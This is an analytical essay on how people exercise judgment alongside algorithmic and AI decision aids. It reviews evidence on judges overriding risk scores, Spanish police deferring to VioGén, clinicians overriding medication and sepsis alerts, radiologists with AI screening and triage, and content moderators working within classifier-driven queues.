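Separating a judge's skill from leniency requires comparing the judge with an algorithm that releases the same number of people. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants. The algorithm would release the 80 with the lowest risk scores. If fewer of the judge's 80 miss court or get arrested again, the judge's departures from the algorithm improved the results.

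*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) made this comparison in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges saw both a risk assessment and a recommendation. The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, and, as in the Wisconsin study, the data didn't show how those people would have behaved if released. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from the results of more lenient judges.

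In one study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. On average, overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. For nearly 70% of the judges, overriding was no better than choosing at random.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court administrator could not have told them apart from override rates alone. The two groups also had similar politics and years of experience, though the good judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

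The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used private information. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money problems, none of which the algorithm considered. The weaker judges gave far more weight to demographic factors, such as race. They also reacted to a kind of private information that was irrelevant to the person in court. They were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that an unrelated defendant on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

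About one judge in ten met the standard of meaningful judgment. Most of the others were free to override the risk scores but lacked the skill to do it well. This conclusion depends on what the judges were supposed to do. The law in that city told them to consider only the risk of misconduct, so leniency toward young defendants would count as an error there, though a sentencing judge in Virginia could defend it. Angelova and colleagues checked whether goals like leniency explained the result and found similar patterns across defendants' ages, races and severity of charges.

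The finding also suggests why places differ so much. Dane County's judge did better than the matrix, at least when both kinds of mistake count equally, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city did worse than their algorithm. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies measure performance differently. The Dane County comparison counts leniency in the judge's favor where the matrix was too harsh, and the other study deliberately doesn't.

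### When the score on the screen was wrong

Child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which phone reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a system fault miscalculated some of the information about families' past contact with child welfare, and workers saw wrong scores without being warned. This gave researchers a set of real cases in which they knew the tool was wrong, which they can rarely get from courts.

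Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied those cases in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). The workers changed their decisions in response to the tool, but they were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval. They corrected only some of the errors. Because these were real calls about children, the result is probably a better guide to everyday work than a laboratory test with invented calls would be.

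This is the clearest case of officials weighing a score, but the workers had an accidental advantage. The tool had garbled the family history, and they could still look up the correct version in the county's data system. If the county's records had themselves been wrong, or if the tool had given the wrong weight to correct facts, nothing on the screen would have exposed the mistake. The study is good evidence that workers can catch a score that conflicts with the file, but much weaker evidence that they can catch errors that the file and the score share.

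The Allegheny evidence also can't show how children would fare if workers had no score. Grimon and Mills tested this in a randomised child protection trial, described in *Better Together?* (2025). When a household was first reported, a random draw decided whether workers would see its risk scores. If so, they saw a score for every child, with the highest emphasised. The household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again. An earlier approach had randomised by day and team, so a family could switch groups between reports, and most reports concern families who are reported more than once.

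The design allows a clean comparison of children's outcomes with and without the tool, but it is less suited to showing how a worker reached a decision. Workers knew about the trial, so they may have read a report more carefully when its score was missing than they would have if scores had never existed. As with the loan specialists, outcomes could also improve simply because workers copied a good score.

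### Spain's police and the 95% figure

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police answer a list of questions, such as whether the man used a weapon. A system called VioGén turns the answers into a risk level. Police check on women at the lowest levels only occasionally. Women at higher levels may get a place in a shelter or regular patrols near their home, and police may track the man's movements.

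Police officers can change the risk level that VioGén assigns, but they rarely do. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that officers kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit by the Eticas foundation, gives the same figure and concludes that the police were in effect leaving the decision to the algorithm. In 2024, officials also gave a figure of about 95% to the *New York Times*, whose investigation was published in The Star as *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024). Since the figure hasn't changed in ten years, some of these reports may be repeating the 2014 study.

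According to the investigation, about 8% of women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported being harmed again. Since 2007, current or former partners have killed at least 247 women whom VioGén had assessed. A judicial review of 98 of those killings found that VioGén had rated 55 of the women at negligible or low risk.

Despite that last figure, the levels did sort women by risk, though far too roughly for an officer to assume that a woman with a low level was safe. The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that in late 2024 about 85% of the women in active cases were rated as facing little risk. If the share was similar in earlier years, the other 15% accounted for 43 of the 98 deaths, despite getting more protection.

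The 95% is also weaker evidence of copying than Eticas suggests. An officer who had never seen VioGén and put every woman in the low group would have matched it on that point about 85% of the time. Officers also answer the questions that the level is based on, so the level already reflects some of their judgment, and an officer who expects a higher level can answer a doubtful question accordingly. In Dane County, the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 70% of the cases where the judge never saw it. Nobody has reported the equivalent figure for Spanish police, so we don't know how much of the 95% is due to deference.

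It would still be surprising if none of it were. The officers probably don't lack information, since they deal with the women and the system uses only the answers on the form. Lack of time may contribute, but Kentucky's judges decided in minutes and still overruled the advice more often than not. The need to justify an override doesn't explain much by itself either, because Allegheny's workers overrode wrong scores even when they had to ask a supervisor.

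Fear of blame may be a stronger reason that officers leave VioGén's risk levels unchanged. An officer who raises a woman's level commits colleagues to patrols they may not have the staff for. If he leaves it unchanged and she is attacked, he can say he followed the system's recommendation. This is Albright's mechanism, and here the recommendation protects the officer who does less. No study has tested this explanation in Spain, and officers would produce the same 95% figure if they sincerely trusted VioGén.

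In 2025 the government introduced a new version, VioGén 2. Spain in English (2025) reports that it drops the "no risk" category and requires police to enter more detail about the victim, and that the Interior Ministry called the changes a scheduled update. The dropped category was the label most likely to persuade officers that they had nothing left to check. Entering more detail will make officers look more closely at each case before they see the risk level, but it may also give them fewer reasons to disagree with that level, because it will already reflect more of what they know.

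## What happened when clinicians were given alerts and flags?

Spanish police almost always keep the risk level that VioGén assigns, but doctors dismiss most medication alerts. When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software may warn her that the drug interacts with another one, that the dose looks wrong or that the patient has an allergy. She can usually dismiss the warning. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of drug-interaction alerts, with a range of 55% to 96% across studies. Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, note that many of the safety alerts for drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm rest on theoretical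 or very low-quality data.

### Are doctors right to override so many alerts?

Doctors might override most alerts because the alerts are poor, or because they have stopped reading them. Researchers investigate this by asking pharmacists or physicians to compare overridden alerts with patients' charts and treatment guidelines. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%. The range was wider in the newer review by O'Sullivan and colleagues, where the share judged inappropriate ran from 3.2% to over 90%.

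Some of this spread comes from the type of alert. Reviewers approved most overrides of allergy alerts, for instance. But results also differed between two studies of interaction alerts in intensive care units. Reviewers judged 82% of the overrides appropriate in one study and none in the other. This gap probably reflects the reviewers' standards as well as the doctors' decisions.

Hospitals often blame overrides on "alert fatigue", in which doctors see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop responding properly to any of them. Researchers rarely test for it. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one defined alert fatigue in a measurable way and only three reported whether overrides were appropriate. They point out that if fatigue were the problem, doctors should dismiss every type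 of alert at similar rates.

In one outpatient study from Poly and colleagues' review, doctors overrode 60% of drug interaction alerts but only 29% of alerts about duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged 12% of the interaction overrides appropriate, compared with 82% of the duplicate-drug overrides. The doctors evidently distinguished between the two types but took the wrong one more seriously. Sending fewer alerts might not have helped them much.

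Doctors often override an allergy alert because the patient has taken the drug before without trouble. The hospital's records may contain this information, even though it seems like something only the doctor would know. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes using records of earlier doses to pick out false alerts. If the software checked those records first, the doctor would have one less alert to dismiss but would still exercise as much judgment.

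The effort of dismissing an alert seems to matter a great deal. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied 123,914 prescriptions that software flagged at a Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in 2024. The hospital used three levels of alert:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Prescriptions stopped |
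|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 96.91% |

The hospital didn't assign the alert levels at random, so some of the difference must come from the kinds of mistake each level covered. Still, a reminder that stops one prescription in a hundred is close to useless, and the mandatory alerts worked because the doctor had no choice.

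At the warning level, doctors were prompted to think but could still disagree. When a doctor gave a reason, the prescription nearly always went through. A pharmacist could review the reason, but the software issued the prescription if the pharmacist didn't answer within 30 seconds. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 prescriptions all year. They turned down about a fifth of those they decided on, so they might well have objected to many of the others.

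The Shanghai figures also show how much an override rate depends on the rules behind the alerts. In April 2024, pharmacists revised the dose limits for a children's nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions for the spray a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Doctors accepted 85% of the year's flags for the spray, and the share of all flagged prescriptions they abandoned rose from 22% in March to 32% in April. An administrator who saw only that rise might have concluded that doctors had become more careful.

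The benefit to patients is less clear. *Making Healthcare Safer IV* concludes, with moderate confidence, that software that checks prescriptions reduces medication errors. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies of interaction alerts, with 43,413 patients. The alerts changed what doctors prescribed, but the drop in harmful interactions was small and could have been due to chance.

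### A sepsis alert that was usually wrong

Medication alerts mostly apply fixed rules. The Epic Sepsis Model instead computes a score from a patient's records and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Its maker, Epic Systems, sells the most common hospital record software in the United States, and more than half of US hospitals have used the model, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

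In 2021, Wong and colleagues at Michigan published the best-known outside test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model, using nearly 40,000 hospital stays. The usual measure for such models is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the outside test found 63%.

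The gap arose partly because Wong and colleagues excluded scores from after a clinician had stepped in. If a doctor suspects sepsis and starts treatment, an alert an hour later is correct but useless to her, so counting it as a success overstates how much the model helps her. Jercich notes in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

The model alerted on nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It caught only 33% of sepsis cases, a figure repeated in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. In 1,000 hospital stays, about 180 patients would have an alert, of whom about 22 would have sepsis, and more than 40 other patients would have sepsis but no alert. Staff therefore had good reason not to rely on either an alert or the absence of one.

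Epic has since released a second version, which is better at ranking patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports a test on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems, where the same measure was between 82% and 92%. But few of the flagged patients had sepsis, there were many alerts, and results varied a lot between institutions. The researchers advise hospitals to test the model on their own patients and find ways to silence some alerts.

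*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* helps explain how a model can rank patients well and still frustrate staff with false alerts. The model scores each patient repeatedly during a stay. Judged over whole stays, version 2 reached 86%, and 14.5% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Judged one prediction at a time, it reached 62%, and about 4% of alerts were right, or roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. Nurses on the ward experience this alert-by-alert performance, though a hospital manager is likely to see the whole-stay figures.

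A nurse who dismissed every one of these alerts unread would be right about 96% of the time, so the cry-wolf effect is easy to understand.

### A "normal" tag and a second look

German breast screening has tried AI in a more careful arrangement, where two radiologists read each woman's scans independently. If either sees something suspicious, they discuss the case with a senior colleague and may call the woman back for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use an AI program made by Vara, a company that employed some of the researchers.

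The program gives two kinds of coarse output. It tags the least suspicious scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist before she opens them. For the most suspicious scans, it has a "safety net" that stays hidden while she reads. If she decides that such a scan is clear, an alert appears with the suspicious area marked, and she has to confirm or change her decision. The program gives no output for the scans in between.

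At least one radiologist used the program for each of 260,739 women. The program classified 3,959 of their scans as suspicious enough for the safety net, but the alert appeared for only 2,233, apparently mostly because radiologists had already spotted the problem in the others. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these alerts (48%), which led to 541 women being called back and 204 being diagnosed with cancer.

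That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts shown, a far higher yield than that of sepsis alerts. The researchers write that radiologists would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second radiologist might have flagged some of them independently.

The radiologists accepted half of the alerts, which suggests they used their own judgment rather than copying the AI. The design helped them do this, because each radiologist formed her own view before seeing the AI's. But nobody yet knows whether they were right to reject the other alerts. Women whose alerts were dismissed had no further tests, so any cancer would show up only later. The researchers plan to check after two to three years.

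A British study suggests that such decisions can go well when reviewers have useful information the AI lacks. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI flagged 1,345 cases for an extra look by senior readers, who called back 55 women and found 11 cancers. They dismissed over half of the flagged cases after looking at the women's earlier scans, which the AI hadn't considered. Earlier scans help because a shadow that hasn't changed in years is much less worrying than a new one.

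The "normal" tag is harder to assess. The program put it on 154,891 scans in the AI group. At least one radiologist disagreed with the tag in 8,032 of those cases, and group discussions of them led to 1,905 women being called back and 20 cancers being found. But some of the disagreement may have come from radiologists who weren't using the program, because for 59% of women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used it.

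Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with no tag. Easy scans are quicker to read even without a tag, and the researchers couldn't time radiologists who worked without the program, so the effect of the tag is unknown.

The raw cancer counts give some reason for concern that the "normal" tag led radiologists to miss cancers. In the comparison group, where neither radiologist filed a report with the program, they found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the AI had rated normal, or 2.3 per 10,000. In the AI group, they found 1.3 per 10,000. By a rough calculation, this difference is borderline statistically significant, and radiologists chose which scans to read with the program, so the two groups may have differed from the start. If the tag did cause the difference, it led radiologists to miss about 16 cancers in the AI group, many fewer than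 the safety net helped them find.

Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag "may exploit automation bias" to good effect, by discouraging radiologists from calling back healthy women. They also calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged normal, detection would still have been about 17% higher than in the comparison group, and callbacks would have been 15% lower. In the AI group, human reading of those scans found 20 cancers but also led to callbacks for 1,885 women who turned out not to have cancer, or about 94 for each cancer found. Setting a threshold means deciding in advance whether this kind of trade-off is worthwhile.

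After adjusting for the radiologists' choices, the researchers estimated that screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.7 without it, with no increase in callbacks. More than half of that gain was in a very early form of cancer, some of which might never have become dangerous. MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, also found higher detection with AI support. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that detection rates among the trial's 105,915 participants were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, and that radiologists did 44% less reading. The AI also helped determine whether one radiologist or two would read a woman's scans, so it influenced how much human judgment each woman got.

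### Who waits when a flagged scan moves up?

Screening can wait a few days, but radiology triage software is meant to save minutes. The FDA's database entry, *Total Product Life Cycle*, lists 65 clearances for such programs from 21 companies.

The clearest evidence that alerts save time comes from stroke care. *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial in which four Houston hospitals switched on an alert program in random order. The time from a patient's arrival to the start of clot removal fell by about 11 minutes. The program also put the whole stroke team into a shared message group, so some of the gain may have come from better communication rather than from the alert itself.

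Flags that only reorder a radiologist's list have a weaker record than stroke alerts. Savage and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage on Noncontrast Head CT Examinations*, found that radiologists at one hospital didn't finish reports sooner when AI flagged suspected brain bleeds. A stroke alert reaches a specialist who might not have heard of the patient yet, while a flag on a reading list goes to someone who was about to read the scan anyway and may already know from the referring doctor that it is urgent.

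Reordering a list also can't make the radiologist read faster. Suppose ten scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. Scans 2 and 9 show a blocked artery. The program flags scan 9, misses scan 2 and wrongly flags scans 4 and 7. The radiologist reads the three flagged scans first and then the rest in order.

| Scan | Finished without flags | Finished with flags |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (blockage, flagged) | 54 minutes | 18 minutes |
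| 4 (false alarm) | 24 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 7 (false alarm) | 42 minutes | 12 minutes |
| 2 (blockage, missed) | 12 minutes | 30 minutes |
| The other six, on average | 33 minutes | 44 minutes |

The flagged patients gain 84 minutes in total, and the others lose the same amount. Only 36 of the minutes gained go to someone who needs them, while the other 48 go to the two patients who were wrongly flagged.

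In this example, the patient whose blockage the AI missed is the worst off. The radiologist reads his scan with full care, but 18 minutes later than if the hospital had never bought the program. In a hospital where new scans keep arriving, flagged cases could overtake him several more times. The argument for coarse outputs was based on the assumption that such a patient would lose only the head start an alert would have given him.

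Triage can still be worthwhile. If minutes matter far more for a stroke than for a routine scan, saving 36 minutes on the stroke can justify a long delay elsewhere. But a hospital that measures only how quickly radiologists read flagged scans will see the time saved and miss the delays, so it should also time the unflagged scans, especially those that turn out to be urgent.

### "The model defers to you"

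An AI can also withhold its answer when it is likely to be wrong. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. It resembles the best arrangement in the fact-checking experiment, where the AI handled the cases where its confidence was high and people handled the rest. Developers have mostly tested it in simulations, which assume that people who get no answer will decide as they would without the AI.

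Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption on 259 clinicians. Each read nine cases based on real patients admitted with severe breathing trouble. Such patients can have pneumonia, heart failure, COPD (a chronic lung disease), any combination of these, or none. Each condition has its own standard treatment, so every case required three separate decisions.

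The clinicians decided the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI scored each condition from 0 to 100. Half the clinicians saw every score. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that were probably wrong, but still saw the patient's other scores. The table shows how clinicians did on the conditions where the AI was mostly wrong.

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores withheld |
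|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given when not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Clinicians who saw wrong scores gave more unneeded treatment and missed more needed treatment. Withholding the scores brought unneeded treatment back to its level without AI, but it did not reduce missed treatment, which stayed about 11 points higher than without AI. Missed treatment can be the more dangerous mistake, since delaying antibiotics for a serious infection may do more harm than giving them to someone who doesn't need them.

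A clinician who reads "the model defers to you" may take it to mean that the AI found nothing, which puts her in a different position from a clinician who has no AI. Jabbour and colleagues tried to prevent this by making clinicians confirm, before they could continue, that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Clinicians who confirmed this once may still have forgotten it in later cases.

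The scores that remain on the screen may also matter. If the AI rates heart failure at 90 and defers on pneumonia, the clinician already has one good explanation for the patient's symptoms and may not look for another. A clinician with no AI has to think of all three conditions herself. In an earlier wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, the AI gave either its whole answer or none of it, and deferring did reduce the harm from wrong predictions. That fits the idea that the problem is withholding only some of the scores, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

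Experience with such software may help. When the AI deferred, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such software at work and by 2 points among those who had. But the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

The experiment has two weaknesses. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the errors made later with AI. The researchers also used the true diagnoses to choose which scores to withhold. A program in real use would have to estimate which of its scores were wrong, so it would show some bad scores and hide some good ones, and would probably help less than this one did.

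Ordinary flagging programs show no alert far more often, and a radiologist who opens an unflagged scan gets no reminder that the program might have missed something. The PRAIM safety net avoids part of this problem because the radiologist commits to an answer before she learns whether the program disagrees. But she knows the safety net is there and may read a little less carefully because of it.

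### Does working with AI wear down skill?

All of these arrangements depend on clinicians being able to tell when the AI is wrong, and that ability seems to come largely from experience. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion after seeing a suggested category, supposedly from an AI. The suggestion came without reasons, yet when it was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

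Other specialties show a similar pattern. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports how nine readers assessed brain scans on which an AI had marked harmless features as bulging arteries. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans unremarkable without the AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable in both cases. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with an AI. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct first estimate after wrong advice from the AI. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Experts with more professional experience relied on the AI less.

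Experience may protect people from an AI's mistakes, so it would be serious if working with AI made them learn less or lose skills they already had. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs draw a box on the screen around anything that looks like an adenoma.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using an AI program for colonoscopy in late 2021. They looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the program arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The 6-point drop is statistically significant,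 though the true drop could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points.

The researchers suggest that doctors who get used to the boxes become less attentive without them. In an accompanying commentary, Omer Ahmad of University College London warned that basic skills could quietly erode. But the study was observational, and other things changed between the two periods it compared. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London pointed out that the number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed.

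The results with AI give some support to Osmani's explanation. After the program was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than the 28.4% they had found before without help. If dependence on the boxes were the only change, doctors using them should have done at least as well as before. A heavier workload or a healthier group of patients would lower detection rates both with and without the program. However, the gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance, so this doesn't rule out some loss of skill.

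Three months is also a short time for doctors who have each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies to lose an ability. They might more easily lose a habit, such as scanning the edges of the picture, which should come back with practice. A study that followed the same doctors for longer, with a steady workload and periods without the program, could show whether they had lost an ability or a habit.

A bare flag gives a doctor more practice at finding problems than a box does, because the box marks where to look. But she gets that practice only on scans she reads properly, and a tag that cuts her reading time to 16 seconds may reduce it.

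## What do reviewers decide in a content-moderation queue?

A content moderator at a large social media platform reads only the posts that reach her queue, and software largely determines which ones do. A radiologist with triage software, by contrast, still reads every scan eventually.

Suppose someone comments "that place deserves to burn" under a restaurant review. A classifier, a program that scores posts for possible rule-breaking, estimates a 60% chance that this is incitement to violence. The platform automatically removes anything above 95% before any employee reads it, sends anything between 40% and 95% to human review, and leaves up the rest, probably unread by any moderator. (The numbers are invented.) The comment therefore joins the review queue.

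Meta's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes how posts on Facebook and Instagram reach human reviewers. Automated systems may remove a post when a violation is nearly certain, and they pass less certain cases to review teams. Even a post that a user reports may not reach a reviewer. If the technology can analyse the reported post, Meta says, it will automatically act on it or leave it up.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people notify a platform of content they believe is illegal. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) states that staff review all such notices manually, and that repeat notices get the original decision.

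The software also ranks the queue. Meta says it ranks posts by how severe the harm could be, how fast they are spreading, and how likely they are to break the rules. A platform could multiply these three factors, using expected views to measure spread.

| Post | Severity (1–10) | Expected views | Chance of violation | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult in a viral thread | 2 | 20,000 | 50% | 20,000 |
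| Violent video | 5 | 3,000 | 70% | 10,500 |
| Restaurant comment | 8 | 500 | 60% | 2,400 |
| Threat in a small group | 10 | 40 | 90% | 360 |

If moderators have time to review only two posts before more arrive, they won't get to the threat, although it is the most severe of the four and the most likely to break the rules. The platform can defend this order because few people will see the threat, but the person named in it might disagree.

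### One power out of three

Content moderation requires decisions about which posts reviewers see, in what order they see them, and whether each post breaks the rules. A moderator may be free to make the last decision but have no say in the other two. If the platform raises its lower threshold from 40% to 70%, the restaurant comment stays up without any moderator approving it. If the platform gives more weight to views, the threat moves further down the queue, however well the moderator judges the posts above it.

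Platforms can also limit how widely a post spreads without removing it. Facebook's DSA report lists about 1.2 million such "demotions" in the EU in the first half of 2025, not counting posts that fact-checkers had rated. All but 26 were automated.

Moderators have some indirect influence. Meta's matching software looks for copies of posts that the company has already found to break its rules, so one decision can remove thousands of copies. Meta also trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions. But a moderator doesn't choose which of her decisions the software will apply to other posts, and her decisions can only provide training data about posts that the software sent her.

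Even on a single post, a moderator's judgment has limits. The Oversight Board, which reviews some of Meta's moderation decisions, considered a post that Meta had removed under its policy on dangerous organisations. The Board recorded that Meta prefers reviewers not to infer what a user intended, so that enforcement is less subjective and easier to do at scale. If the intention is unclear, the default under that policy is removal. The rules may therefore discourage a moderator from using what she knows, even when she is sure from the context that a user was reporting on an extremist group and not praising it.

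### How much do people still remove?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large platforms to publish figures on their moderation. TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them without human review, according to Social Media Today. TikTok reported 3,738 moderators for the EU, 41% fewer than the 6,354 it reported in October 2024.

The overall percentage hides large differences between kinds of content. These are Facebook's EU removals for the first half of 2025, excluding advertisements and marketplace listings:

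| Reason for removal | Posts removed | Removed automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 10.9 million | 99% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2.9 million | 94% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1.4 million | 15% |
| Hateful conduct | 0.9 million | 49% |
| Violence and incitement | 0.7 million | 11% |
| All reasons | 23.8 million | 81% |

Without spam, the automated share falls from 81% to 66%. People still made most of the removals for bullying and incitement, where the same words can be a threat or a joke between friends. This resembles the division of labour that worked best in the fact-checking experiment, although that experiment had no queue limiting which doubtful statements people reviewed.

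Error rates are harder to establish. TikTok said 97.6% of its automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", according to Social Media Today. If that rate held in the next half-year, automation wrongly removed about 2.3 million uploads. People removed about 6.1 million in the same period, counting both correct and mistaken removals.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* estimates that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct worldwide. Meta also reports the errors as less than 0.1% of everything people posted, which makes them seem much rarer. Both figures can be true because the platforms remove less than 1% of posts. The figures combine human and automated removals, so readers can't use them to compare the accuracy of the two. In the following quarter, the number of false positives more than doubled, according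 to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*.

The figure from appeals is much higher. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users appealed through the platforms' own procedures. This isn't a general error rate, since people presumably appeal when they think they have a good case, though many users with a good case never appeal.

None of these figures includes the harmful posts that stayed up. Meta acknowledged in *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) that people sometimes see harmful content more because nobody detects or reports it than because removal is slow.

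### What happens at the moderator's desk

There is little public evidence on how commercial moderators reach their decisions. The TikTok figures work out at about 1,600 human removals per moderator in six months, or roughly 13 per working day. They don't count the posts that moderators review and leave up, so we can't tell from them how long a moderator spends on each post or how often she disagrees with the classifier. Written reasons would help, but Meta noted in the Oversight Board case that moderators don't have to record any beyond classifying the content. It could not explain why two reviewers had wrongly removed the post.

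What the screen shows beside the post also matters. Facebook's reviewers may have a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations. Like the machine suggestions in the text-labelling experiment, the highlights could draw attention away from whatever is left unmarked, such as a threat that contains no slur. This is a guess, because the experiment involved a different task.

The closest experiment on showing or hiding a classifier's verdict is probably Google DeepMind's. Raters who saw a verdict with a confidence score did worse when the AI was wrong. Those raters were checking facts, which is a different kind of judgment from deciding whether a joke counts as harassment. A moderator who sees "92% likely harassment" may take it as information about both the post and where the company draws the line.

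### Letting people decide when the model acts

In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022), 240 online workers helped decide when a classifier could act, a power moderators usually lack. They chose keywords as rules instead of judging posts one at a time. The system would report a comment only if it contained one of the person's keywords and the classifier also labeled it toxic.

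This differs from the keyword filters that volunteer moderators on Reddit already use, which catch every comment containing a given word. A filter for "you" would catch too many harmless comments, but "you" worked well as a condition for the classifier on Wikipedia comments because the model was good at telling personal attacks from ordinary uses of the word.

The participants searched real comments for a word, looked at the results, and decided whether to add the word to their list. One group wrote plain filters without AI. The other three saw the classifier's label on each comment, and two of those also saw some explanation of how the classifier worked. Participants earned 10 cents for every 100 toxic comments their rules caught and lost 10 cents for every 100 harmless ones, so the researchers had already weighted the two kinds of mistake equally.

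On Wikipedia comments, which resembled the classifier's training data, the comments reported by the combination of rules and classifier were toxic more often than those reported by either the classifier alone or the plain filters. On Reddit comments, the combination again did better than the classifier alone, but no better than the plain filters. The classifier performed poorly on Reddit. Even when Lai and colleagues raised its threshold to 93%, only 58% of the comments it reported were toxic. They had once run a version of the classifier on a live Reddit forum, but the moderators asked them to turn it off because of the false alarms.

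Explanations made people faster but also influenced the rules they wrote. One group saw the 15 words that the classifier relied on most, and many copied from that list. One common swear word on the list often appears in friendly Reddit comments. On Reddit, this group's rules, taken together, were less accurate than both plain filters and the rules written by people who saw only labels.

The experiment shows that untrained people can make useful decisions about where to trust a model, but not that they would keep judging afterwards. Once a rule is in force, the system can act on thousands of comments that the person who wrote it never reads, and it ignores toxic comments that contain none of the keywords. The rules also don't set the order of any later review, so somebody else has to decide it.

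### The same post among different neighbours

A filter changes both the size of a moderator's queue and the proportion of posts in it that violate the rules. That proportion can affect how she judges each post.

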